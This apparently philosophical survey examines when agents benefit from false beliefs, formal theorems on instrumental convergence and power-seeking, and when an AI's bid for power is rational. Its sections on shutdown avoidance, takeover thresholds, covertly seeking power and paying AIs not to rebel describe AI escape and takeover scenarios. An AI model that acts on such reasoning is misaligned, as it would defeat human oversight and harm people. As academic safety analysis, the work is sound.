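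An agent biased toward the present may want a false belief. Suppose a woman has a project that will take 4 units of effort tomorrow and has a 0.6 chance of paying 10 units later. Today, she thinks the expected 6 units are worth the effort. Tomorrow, however, she will count the effort in full but the later payoff at half its value, so the 6 will count as 3 and she will give up. If she believed her chance of success was 0.9, the expected payoff would count as 4.5 and she would do the work. *Self-confidence and personal motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) studies people with imperfect willpower who have this reason to stay confident and do so through selective memory. But if the woman's real chance were 0.3, the same belief would make her overconfident, and she would spend 4 units of effort on an expected return of 3.

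Pinker objects that distorting a belief is a poor way to correct one's behaviour. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth trying, but a person tries only things that seem more than 50% likely to succeed. Persuading him that the chance is 70% would get him to act, but so would lowering his threshold to 30%, and he would still know the real chance. Changing the belief is worse because other decisions may depend on it. A man who always dresses too warmly could adjust his thermometer to read 5 degrees too high. But on a night when the temperature falls to 30°F, the thermometer would read 35°F, and he would leave his plants outside to freeze.

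Pinker applies this argument to "any computational system". It is less convincing for people, who often can't change their own thresholds, and that inability is part of what weak willpower means. An AI that can edit its own decision rule can change its threshold more easily, and Omohundro's argument about wasted resources gives it a reason to do so. An AI that is biased towards the present and can't rewrite itself is in the same position as the woman at the party.

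### When a belief is valuable in itself

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a person choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who prefers the novel for its suspense. A free plot summary would spoil the suspense, so she is better off not reading the summary. A commenter on the post replies that reading the novel without knowing the ending and reading it knowing the ending are different acts, and that the summary makes the first impossible. That may be enough to defend the theorem, but it doesn't give her a reason to read the summary.

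The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker made a similar argument for false beliefs in *Optimal Expectations* (2005). On their account, the ideal amount of self-deception is small but greater than zero. Optimism lets people enjoy looking forward to good things, but it also leads to worse decisions. Small errors do little harm because a nearly right decision usually works almost as well as the best one. Suppose overestimating one's chances by *d* adds 0.2 × *d* units of pleasant anticipation and loses *d*² units through bad decisions. An error of 0.1 then gains 0.02 and loses 0.01, which leaves the person better off, while an error of 0.3 gains 0.06 and loses 0.09, which leaves them worse off.

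An AI would have a motive to avoid the truth only if its utility function assigned value to its own beliefs. For example, a medical system whose utility depended on how *confident* it was that its patients were healthy could gain a lot by ignoring bad test results.

### Blurred evidence and unusual attitudes to risk

In one of Ahmed and Salow's counterexamples, a clock has one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. You can judge the hand's position only to within one place, so if it points to 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so looking makes "even" seem more likely when the truth is odd, and vice versa. Suppose a bet on either costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Without looking, you think each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so you buy neither. After looking, you buy the one you think has a two-thirds chance, and it always loses.

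According to Ahmed and Salow, you can't tell exactly which possibilities your glance has ruled out, so you can't avoid this problem by reasoning that 52, 53 and 54 are the possibilities left open only when the hand is at 53. Some philosophers deny that anyone's evidence can be hidden from them in this way. A machine that stores every camera reading as an exact number seems to escape the problem if it can consult its records and knows how its camera works.

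Other counterexamples involve agents who don't follow the expected utility rule. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 100, and you can choose to win either $5 million if it is from 2 to 11 or $1 million if it is from 1 to 11. Most people choose the first option. Now suppose both options also pay $1 million if the number is from 12 to 100. The second option now guarantees $1 million, and most people prefer it.

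Suppose you have both preferences and, before each choice, can find out for free whether the number is above 11. If it is, your choice makes no difference. If it isn't, the two choices become identical, so you will presumably decide both the same way, against one of your original preferences. In at least one case, then, you have a reason not to ask. An expected utility maximiser can't have this pair of preferences, though some decision theorists consider them perfectly rational. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem also doesn't hold for agents whose beliefs are too vague to express as exact probabilities, at least under plausible existing rules for how such agents decide.

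### Why it is harder to believe against the evidence

An agent can choose ignorance without deceiving itself. The woman who declines the test still believes, correctly, that each level of harm is equally likely. Epistemic rationality concerns how she responds to the evidence she has, and she has responded to it properly. Believing something *against* the evidence is harder, because the usefulness of a belief is not evidence that it is true. Parfit imagines learning that he is fatally ill and paying a hypnotist to make him believe he is healthy. The hypnotist would also have to make him forget the visit, because if he remembered why he had the belief, he would know it was false.

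Philosophers have found two paradoxes that come from treating self-deception like deceiving someone else. The *static paradox* is that a self-deceiver would have to hold two contradictory beliefs at once, knowing the truth as the liar and believing the lie as the victim. The *dynamic paradox* is that a self-deceiver would have to know about the trick to carry it out, but a trick usually fails if the victim knows about it.

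According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson's solution was to put a boundary in the mind between the conflicting attitudes. Mele thinks most self-deception needs neither a boundary nor a plan. He discusses a 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda in which students read an article claiming that caffeine caused a disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, and less convincing than the men did. When the article described a milder danger, the gap between the two groups of women disappeared. The worried women might have looked harder for flaws or read less carefully. Either would explain the result without supposing that they first believed the article and then set out to deceive themselves.

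An agent that could see all of its own reasoning would have no boundary of the kind Davidson describes. It could also notice if it was examining unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence, and correct for the difference. If it chose not to, it would know that its conclusion was unreliable. Real systems may have much less insight into themselves, and experiments are needed to find out whether language models rationalise as people do.

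A person can get around the dynamic paradox by forgetting the deception. In Mele's example, Ike, a forgetful prankster, writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class that day, knowing that it is false. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it, because he has forgotten what he did and doesn't suspect himself. If he remembered that he would have written the entry however the class had gone, he could learn nothing about the class from it.

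Selective memory distorts a person's beliefs less if he knows, even in general terms, that he tends to forget bad news. Suppose a man's manager writes to him after every bad month and never after a good one. Half of his months are bad, and he forgets half of the letters. If he ignored his forgetting, he would conclude that a month went well whenever he couldn't remember a letter. If he takes it into account, he will put the chance of a good month at 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds. He recalls no letter for three-quarters of the months, and he knows the rest were bad, so his average confidence that a month was good is 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5, which matches the actual share of good months. He can still be wrong about a particular month, but he isn't overconfident on average.

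A computer could carry out Ike's plan more thoroughly than Ike, by deleting the true record, inserting a false one and erasing all trace of the change. But if it later understood that it sometimes had reasons to do this, it would have to be suspicious of all its records, even the accurate ones. It could trust the false record completely only if it also lost that understanding of itself, and it would then be worse at predicting its own behaviour in every other plan.

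## Power as a means to almost any fixed goal

An agent with accurate beliefs and a fixed goal still has to decide how much of the world to control. Omohundro expected it to acquire resources, because they help with almost any goal. Bostrom broadened this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He held that some things improve an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

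Most of these have exceptions. Software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy, as long as something with its goals survives. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the need to keep one's goals. Intelligence is also not always worth the resources it uses. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain.

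Bostrom saw fewer limits on resources, at least for a superintelligence without rivals. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use matter from other stars to build computers that planned for the planet and defences that protected it. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep recounting them after making them, because each check would make it very slightly more confident of success. If it gave up nothing by acquiring resources and had no better option, it would never stop. He adds that expansion might not be worthwhile if the agent faced equally powerful competitors or lacked cheap technology.

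His case was informal, and later writers tried to prove parts of it.

### Resources in places the agent does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a model in which a machine with no interest in people usually would not leave them alone. The paper responds to writers such as Mark Waser, who had argued that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade are also useful for most goals.

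The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent shares out its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Its resources determine which actions are available, and an action may use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state *s* of each region:

U = u<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + u<sub>2</sub>(*s*<sub>2</sub>) + … + u<sub>*n*</sub>(*s*<sub>*n*</sub>).

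The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it gives every state of that region the same value.

Suppose an agent makes paperclips in region 1 and is indifferent to region 2, where people live. It has 10 spare units of energy, which it could use to cover the people's farmland with solar panels. The panels would return the 10 units and then produce 5 more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a plan a *cheap lunch*, because it needs resources to start but eventually returns them all. Adding the cheap lunch to the agent's existing plan cannot lower its utility, because paperclip production goes on as before and region 2 contributes the same amount to its utility whatever happens there. If the extra 5 units would allow even one more paperclip, the agent builds the panels.

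In this model, a powerful agent leaves the people's region alone only if its utility function assigns value to what happens there, and even then the people may not be safe. The agent trades with people only while it gains more from trade than it would from force.

The result depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. If the agent slightly preferred farmland to panels, an extra paperclip might not be worth losing the farmland. The model also lets regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, whereas in reality things like smoke and armies cross borders.

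### Two rooms and an off switch

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) considers all possible goals at once. (Turner later argued that training with reward need not produce an agent that wants reward.) Its main example is a small environment, which can be pictured as a robot in a hallway. The robot can switch itself off permanently or enter the room on its left or right, and it can never return to the hallway. Each room has two places beyond its doorway. In the right-hand room, the robot can stay at either place or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay at only one place, and from the other it has to go straight back to the first.

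That makes eight states: the hallway, being off, two doorways and four places. A *reward function* gives each state a number. Suppose the robot maximises its average reward over an endless future, so that only where it ends up matters. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, describes a reward function in which being off is worth 3, each place in the left-hand room 2, each place in the right-hand room 1, and everything else 0. A robot with these rewards switches itself off.

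The eight numbers can be shuffled among the eight states in 1,680 different ways. Being off is the single best ending in 321 of these, or about 19%. In the rest, the robot can do at least as well by staying on.

Turner and colleagues define "most" by this kind of shuffling. A claim holds for most reward functions if, whichever function one starts with, at least as many of its shuffled versions satisfy the claim as satisfy the opposite claim. To prove that going right is better than going left in this sense, they pair the shuffled versions. Take any reward function that makes left better than right, and swap the rewards of the two rooms. The robot can now do on the right everything it could previously do on the left, so right is better. Each function that makes left better therefore has its own partner that makes right better. Right can also be better under functions without such a partner,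 because it has an extra place to stay.

A similar argument applies to shutdown. If the robot shuts down, it can end up in only one state, but if it stays on, it has more than one place to end up. The original theorem showed that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the shuffled versions of any reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this bound to three-quarters for the same environment. The tendency to avoid shutdown is probably stronger in larger environments. In the video game Pac-Man, dying at once leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other endings open. The 2022 paper suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour immediate death.

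Turner and colleagues also define the power that a state *s* gives an agent:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in the state, and V\*(*s*) is the total reward an ideal agent could collect from there onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each step compared with the step before. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent can't change the state it is already in. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit when the agent looks far ahead. Power is thus how well an agent could expect to do from a given state if it didn't yet know its goal.

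If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number. A place in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average value of the higher of two such numbers. The place in the left-hand room where the robot can stay has a power of about 0.58 for a very patient agent.

A choice that leads to more power in this sense isn't always optimal. Suppose a driver can go north to a junction with roads to three towns, or north-east to a junction with roads to only two of them. In an example with this structure, Turner and colleagues calculate a power of 3/4 for the first junction and 2/3 for the second. Yet the north-east road is the better choice two-thirds of the time, because going north is a detour unless the driver wants the third town.

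Their theorems apply to ideal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Learned behaviour is rarely ideal, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned systems. The original paper conjectured, but did not prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents".

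### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

Tarsney drops the assumption that an agent collects a reward at every step. His agent moves through a *decision tree*. At some forks the agent chooses a branch, at others the branch is random, and every path ends in an outcome. The agent's plan for what to do at each of its own forks determines the probability of every outcome, and this set of probabilities is called a *lottery*. The agent can obtain only certain lotteries from any point in the tree, and having more power means, roughly, having a larger set of them to choose from.

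To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney imagines a utility function generated at random under three conditions:

- Exchanging the utilities of any outcomes gives a function that is exactly as probable, so no outcome has an advantage from the start.
- No range of possible utility functions has zero probability.
- The agent has no chance of valuing all outcomes equally, because it would then have no goals.

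He then compares two options, A and B, using four senses of "more power". The results hold for every way of generating utility functions that meets the three conditions.

| A gives more power than B if … | A random agent is … |
|---|---|
| *Inclusion*: A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | more likely to choose A than B |
| *Interiority*: A offers every lottery that B offers, and every small variation on each | certain to choose A |
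| *Permuted inclusion*: inclusion would hold if some outcomes traded places | at least as likely to choose A as B |
| *Permuted interiority*: interiority would hold if some outcomes traded places | more likely to choose A than B |

The proofs for inclusion and interiority are short. With inclusion, the agent can get from A anything it could get from B, so B can be as good as A but never better. For some utility functions, one of A's extra lotteries is the best, so more utility functions favour A than B. With interiority, the agent can start from its favourite lottery in B and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Any agent that prefers one outcome to another wants to make this change, and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to make it.

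Several items on Bostrom's list roughly fit these definitions. A destroyed agent gets whatever lottery the world produces without it. A surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has other choices. Money and computing power come close to interiority if they help bring about any outcome at all, although Tarsney admits this is an idealisation.

Real choices rarely satisfy inclusion, because nearly every option rules something out. Someone who moves to Norway gains some possibilities and loses those of moving to Peru. The permuted versions can compare such options because they consider how wide the choice is, not which outcomes it contains. But they also predict less, as an example with three outcomes shows. Suppose an agent will end up on a coast, in a forest or in a desert:

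| | Coast | Forest | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's only lottery | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| A's first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| A's second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping the coast and the forest would turn B's lottery into A's first lottery. A also has a second lottery, so it gives more power by permuted inclusion.

If the coast is worth 1, the forest 0.4 and the desert 0, B is worth 1/2 + 0.4/3, or about 0.63, and A's best lottery is worth about 0.53, so the agent chooses B. If the forest is instead worth 1 and the coast 0.4, B is worth about 0.53 and A's second lottery about 0.73, so the agent chooses A. The desert is equally likely in every lottery, so the choice depends only on whether the agent prefers the coast or the forest. A random agent is equally likely to prefer either. A's extra lottery benefits only agents that would have chosen A anyway, so the additional power does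 not make a random agent more likely to choose A.

### Where power stops predicting choices

Tarsney proves that no single measure of power can rank every pair of options and show which one a random agent would probably choose.

Suppose the agent faces the same three destinations and can have either a veto or a boost. The veto rules out one destination of its choice and leaves an even chance of the other two. The boost raises the probability of one destination of its choice to 3/5 and leaves 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please values two destinations at 1 and the third at 0. The veto guarantees it a utility of 1, while the boost gives it an expected utility of 4/5. An agent that is hard to please values only one destination at 1 and the others at 0, so its expected utility is 1/2 with the veto and 3/5 with the boost.

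Tarsney's three conditions allow a random process that nearly always produces easily pleased agents, but also one that nearly always produces agents that are hard to please. Easily pleased agents would tend to choose the veto and the others the boost, so no measure that ranks one option above the other is right about both processes. Predicting the choice requires some information about the agent's goals.

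Near-absolute power is the exception. An agent that could bring about any outcome it chose with certainty would get a utility of 1 however hard it was to please. Absolute power is therefore at least as good as any other position for every expected utility maximiser, and strictly better than most. Expected utility changes smoothly with probabilities, so an agent that could bring about almost anything with near certainty would be almost as well off. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of controlling nearly everything than about agents surrounded by rivals, for whom seeking power has drawbacks and may mean giving up other things they want.

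### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that discussions of convergence run together three claims of very different strength:

- *Usefulness*: power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- *Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- *Catastrophic pursuit*: they would probably pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

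In stating the thesis, Bostrom claims that power is useful for almost any goal and infers that agents would pursue it. Thorstad objects that money would serve many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, Gallow says that a billionaire's money would be useful to him, but he isn't likely to pursue it because that would take time he values more.

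Tarsney's results partly answer the billionaire objection, because they concern what an agent would choose, not just what it would be glad to have. For options that his definitions can rank, they directly support the claim that an agent would pursue power. Another possible reply is that acquiring resources would have very little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the downsides are small has already assumed something about its desires.

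The bank robbery needs a different answer, because Thorstad refuses on the grounds that he values things the robbery would damage. An agent that placed no value on them would take the money, just as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent covers the farmland with panels. The argument therefore still holds for agents whose goals omit people, but the example shows that the danger depends on whether real systems will have such goals, which the theorems don't establish.

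The argument that agents would pursue power catastrophically has a further gap, because one agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. Tarsney leaves open when an agent would have reason to disempower others, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand this either.

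According to Thorstad, the main weakness of the shutdown result is that it doesn't show that a machine would try to take over. If a machine were already trying, its resistance to being switched off would matter a great deal. But an agent that keeps its options open to be in the best position to save whales fits the theorem equally well. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne supply the missing argument for one kind of agent, a far-sighted reward-seeker, which they say would try to take over because people could interrupt its reward. I know of no general theorem that does the same for most goals.

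*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions even the claim that power is useful. It argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts, including those based on raising the goal's probability, do not support the dangerous form of his thesis. Tarsney's version is less exposed to this objection because it depends only on which option has the higher expected utility.

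### If an AI's desires really were random

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI called Sia has random desires, and asks what it would be rational for Sia to do. He assumes that how much Sia likes a possible world has the same average for every world, and is as likely to be above that average by a given amount as below it. He also assumes that how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much it likes another.

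For a one-off choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with Tarsney's results, because each option leads to just one lottery, so neither gives more power. But Gallow also lets Sia care about *how* an outcome comes about. If it wants to calculate the digits of pi, for instance, it may not want to interrupt the calculation to turn humanity into computers. When every outcome includes a record of the choice that led to it, the two options share no outcomes. Inclusion and interiority then never hold, and only the permuted definitions can compare the options.

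With three or more options, Sia tends to favour those that leave less to chance. An option's expected utility is an average of the values Sia gives to the worlds it might lead to, and averages of random numbers vary less than single random numbers do. If the values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an option has a standard deviation of

σ × √(Σ P(*w*)²),

where P(*w*) is the probability of each world *w*. This equals σ for a certain outcome, 0.71σ for an even gamble between two worlds and 0.5σ for an even gamble among four. The certain outcome is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one illustration with three options, Sia chooses the most predictable 38% of the time and the least predictable 29% of the time.

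This bias need not lead Sia to seek power. If Sia made itself more intelligent, it could not foresee what it would decide afterwards, so self-improvement may leave more to chance.

A second bias looks more like power-seeking. Suppose Sia is offered ten different prizes, one each day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being Sia's favourite, so Sia will probably wait. In general, Sia favours choices that allow more choices later, which resembles Turner and colleagues' result.

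Gallow denies that this amounts to a desire for power, or even for survival. In his example, Sia, an agent with random desires, can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. More of its possible plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so it will probably play.

This is a good reason not to equate keeping options open with staying alive, but it is less reassuring about the agents that worry Bostrom. Sia plays because it may value "safe after three rounds" quite differently from "safe after one", for no further reason. A paperclip maximiser values the two equally unless the number of paperclips differs, so it would take the safe option.

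The size of the biases is also in dispute. Gallow points out that someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to say either. His general result guarantees only that, among *n* options, Sia chooses each with a probability of at least 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which is 25% for three options and 12.5% for four. Tarsney rightly remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, but his theorems do not establish that figure for the choices such an agent would really face. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats people's ability to override a machine as a hindrance to it whatever its goal, concedes that the size of the bias remains an open question.

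### Dreamland

Thorstad challenges the method of counting shuffled rewards by changing the robot's environment. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep. The robot can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, so Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it over entering either room.

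Dreamland can be the best choice for far more reward functions than either room. Suppose Dreamland has 100 states, and each reward function gives 1 to a single state and 0 to all others. With one such function for each state, Dreamland is the best choice for 100 of them, the left-hand room for two and the right-hand room for two.

Thorstad thinks a defender of the theorem has two answers, and both have drawbacks. One is to accept that most agents would go to Dreamland. The threat would then be easy to remove, since designers could tell their machines about Dreamland. The other is to say that an intelligent agent would notice that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and would value them about equally. But then the number of states doesn't predict what the agent will do, which also casts doubt on the claim that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state among many.

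The theorem itself doesn't resolve this problem. The best reply I can see is to take the second answer and assume that the agent's goal concerns the outside world. Every state in Dreamland then serves that goal about as badly as being off. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would make no paperclips in either condition, so it would avoid both. The conclusion then holds for such agents, but it relies on an assumption about what they care about, which the theorem was supposed to do without. Tarsney's framework has a similar problem, because treating all outcomes alike gives different results depending on how finely one divides the world into outcomes.

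Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. If he added blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, most ways of shuffling the four numbers would rank a crime highest, yet he would be no more likely to commit one.

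Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They noted that some shuffled versions of a reward function may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good one. They answered that designers may still find it hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, but this is a claim about engineering that the theorem does not prove.

### How training draws goals

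The theorems make different assumptions about where goals come from. Turner and colleagues count every shuffled version of a reward function once. Tarsney treats utility assignments as equally probable if they differ only by an exchange of utilities between outcomes, and Gallow gives all possible worlds the same average value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider a single agent that is indifferent to some part of the world, rather than drawing goals at random.

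Training does not draw goals in any of these ways, because developers choose which tasks earn a reward. A goal of curing a disease and a goal of spreading it are therefore not equally likely. Tarsney says he has not argued that real AI agents' goals will be anything close to random. Gallow finds it reasonable to think that a system trained for a task is more likely to have that task as a goal than any other particular goal. The theorems therefore describe defaults in Tarsney's statistical sense, but are much less informative about defaults in Omohundro's sense, which depend on what ordinary training produces.

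Training might make power-seeking less or more likely than random goals would. Thorstad expects it to be less likely, because systems trained on vast amounts of human writing understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model could recognise that the plan was wrong. It is weaker evidence of what a far more capable agent would do, since an agent can know a moral reason without acting on it.

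*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect AI systems to seek power by default. Seeking power often leads to rewarded results, so training may strengthen the habit. Penalising it whenever someone notices might not help, because a system could learn to seek power discreetly or where nobody is monitoring.

The known mistakes of trained systems also don't look like random draws. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In new surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant. In new surroundings, it cut them down as fast as it could and destroyed the forest. Thorstad points out that both systems were very simple and that neither mistake comes close to a desire to disempower humanity.

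Both points are fair, but training pushed the agent toward the first mistake. Keys had been useful only for opening chests, yet the agent kept gathering them when it no longer needed more. If its goals had been shuffled at random, it would have been no more likely to collect keys than to stand in a corner. Training made collecting keys more likely because it had so often come just before success. Money, computing power and access to other systems could play the same part in the training of more capable agents. If so, training would produce agents that value some kinds of power for their own sake more often than choosing goals at random would.

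## How much power it is rational to seek

An agent may value power as a means to other goals or because training instilled the habit. Either way, whether a bid for more power is rational depends on its chance of success, how bad failure would be and how well the agent is already doing. The agent may therefore pass up a chance to gain power, just as a shopkeeper who would love to own the whole street may refuse to bet her shop on it.

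### When a bid is worth the risk

Suppose an agent can either leave things as they are or make a single bid for power, which succeeds with probability *p*. Let success be worth 1. Since absolute power is at least as good as any other position for an expected utility maximiser, as Tarsney showed, 1 can serve as the top of the scale. Let *s* be the value of the status quo and *f* the value of failure. The bid has an expected utility of *p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*, and the agent should make it when this is greater than *s*. Rearranging gives

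*p* > (*s* − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

If people would switch the agent off after a failed bid, *f* might be 0, and the threshold is then simply *s*. Here are four agents in that position:

| Agent | Value of the status quo | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Holds 1% of all resources, and its utility equals its share | 0.01 | over 1% |
| Holds 1%, and its utility is the square root of its share | 0.1 | over 10% |
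| Holds 1%, and its utility is the square of its share | 0.0001 | over 0.01% |
| Has a goal that is already 99% achieved | 0.99 | over 99% |

The agents that hold 1% all follow the expected utility rule and differ only in how much they value having more. The agent with the square-root function has *diminishing returns*, because each unit of resources adds less utility than the one before. The agent with the squared function has increasing returns, which make it reckless. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes a more extreme case, in which an agent wants a townhouse whose owner has wired the burglar alarms to a bomb. The agent's best plan has a one in eighty billion chance of working and would otherwise almost certainly destroy everything it has, but its returns increase so steeply that it would accept those odds.

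Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, concluded from this kind of comparison that an AI that could plausibly but not confidently defeat humanity is less dangerous for two reasons. It is less likely to win, and it has less motive to fight when it could cooperate instead.

The value of failure matters as much as the value of the status quo. For the agent with the square-root function, *s* is 0.1. If a failed bid brought only a mild penalty, so that *f* was 0.09, the agent would need only about a 1% chance of success. If failure were as bad as success is good, so that *f* was −1, it would need a 55% chance. If its developers were about to delete it anyway, *s* and *f* would both be 0, and any chance of success would be enough.

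*Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses how developers could argue that an AI system is safe, suggests changing both values. Developers could give an AI resources for behaving well, such as control of a large server after a few years of work, and restrict its options if they caught it behaving badly. But controlling a server also makes a bid for power more likely to succeed, so the reward can raise *p* as well as *s*.

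### Power that is free and safe

The agent whose goal is 99% achieved seems almost harmless only because it would lose everything if it failed. Suppose it finds some idle computers that might help with the remaining 1%, and that nobody would notice or mind if it tried to use them. A failed attempt would leave it where it started, so *f* equals *s* and the threshold falls to 0. The agent should try to use the computers, however small the chance that they will help.

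An agent with a limited desire for power is therefore different from an agent with none. An agent with none would value success no more than the status quo, so it would leave the computers alone even if taking them had no downside. The nearly satisfied agent leaves them alone only if taking them has a downside, though a small one can be enough. If making the bid lowers the utility of success from 1 to 1 − *c*, the nearly satisfied agent will refuse even certain success when *c* is more than 0.01. The agent with 1% of all resources and a utility equal to its share would refuse certain success only if *c* were more than 0.99.

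Capping an agent's utility function need not make it stop once it has enough. The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. The miser who wanted at least 100 coins, and had no use for more, is a maximiser with a capped utility function, not a satisficer. If she is 99.9% sure that her coins are safe and a guard would make her 99.99% sure, the guard raises her expected utility by 0.0009. She will accept a free guard, and then a second. Bostrom's AI keeps recounting its 32 paperclips for the same reason.

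A true satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level, say 0.95. If working in a rented workshop would give it 0.96, it may do that and stop searching. But seizing every factory in town might give it 0.99, which is also acceptable, and the rule gives it no reason to prefer the workshop. Its choice may depend on which plan it thinks of first. It could even build a maximiser to do the job, since that would probably reach 0.95 too.

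Satisficing also gives little reason to think that more rational agents show more restraint. Simon proposed it for people and organisations that cannot examine every option, and it makes sense when further searching would take more effort than the likely improvement is worth. A more capable agent can search with less effort, so it has less reason to settle for an option that is merely good enough. If it already knew that seizing the factories was worth 0.99 after accounting for every drawback, choosing the workshop would break the expected utility rule.

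### Paying an agent not to try

Diminishing returns can raise the threshold without breaking that rule. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to have steeply diminishing returns to resources, so that people could afford to pay them not to rebel.

Their example is an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If its utility is proportional to its resources, only an offer of more than half the universe will stop it from trying. Now suppose that its utility for a wealth of *w* dollars is

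u(*w*) = 1 − e<sup>−0.01*w*</sup>.

This function gives $100 a value of 0.63, $394 a value of 0.98 and the whole universe a value of almost exactly 1. The AI can rebel, with a 50% chance of gaining the universe and otherwise ending up with nothing, or it can cooperate in return for a payment that it thinks people are 51% likely to make. Rebelling has an expected value of about 0.5. Cooperating for $394 has an expected value of 0.51 × 0.98, which before rounding is very slightly more, so the AI cooperates. Spread over time, the payment comes to about 10 cents a day.

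The AI in this example cares much more about its chance of getting something than about the amount, so people can make a deal with it whenever it thinks they are more likely to pay than it is to succeed in rebelling. A much less cautious AI, with 0.000001 in place of 0.01 in the formula, would want about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought considers even that affordable for very capable labour. An AI that is too cautious, however, might steal $10 with near certainty instead of waiting for a larger but less certain payment.

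These preferences violate no rule of instrumental rationality, though they look foolish because hardly anyone would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe. An agent with this utility function is an expected utility maximiser, so it does not fall into the circular trades that Omohundro described, and Forethought argues that it would have no obvious reason to give up its caution on reflection. An agent that values every paperclip equally, however many it has, violates no rule of instrumental rationality either, so rationality alone can't explain why an AI would have the cautious function unless someone trained it to. Thornley and MacAskill suspect that diminishing returns are a large part of why people so rarely try to take over the world, but that would be a fact about human tastes rather than about rationality.

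Developers may be able to instil such a preference. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote first-person descriptions of a cautious character, trained four language models to behave as if the description were always in front of them, and offered the models hypothetical gambles. The two Gemma models learned the character almost fully, and their caution about money carried over strongly to computing time and less strongly to saving lives. The two Qwen models changed much less. As side effects of the training, the larger Gemma model became too cautious on the gambles designed to test how finely it judged risk, and all four models grew more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. None of the gambles gave a model a real opportunity to seize anything, so we don't know whether the caution would extend to a real takeover.

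### Carlsmith's three prerequisites

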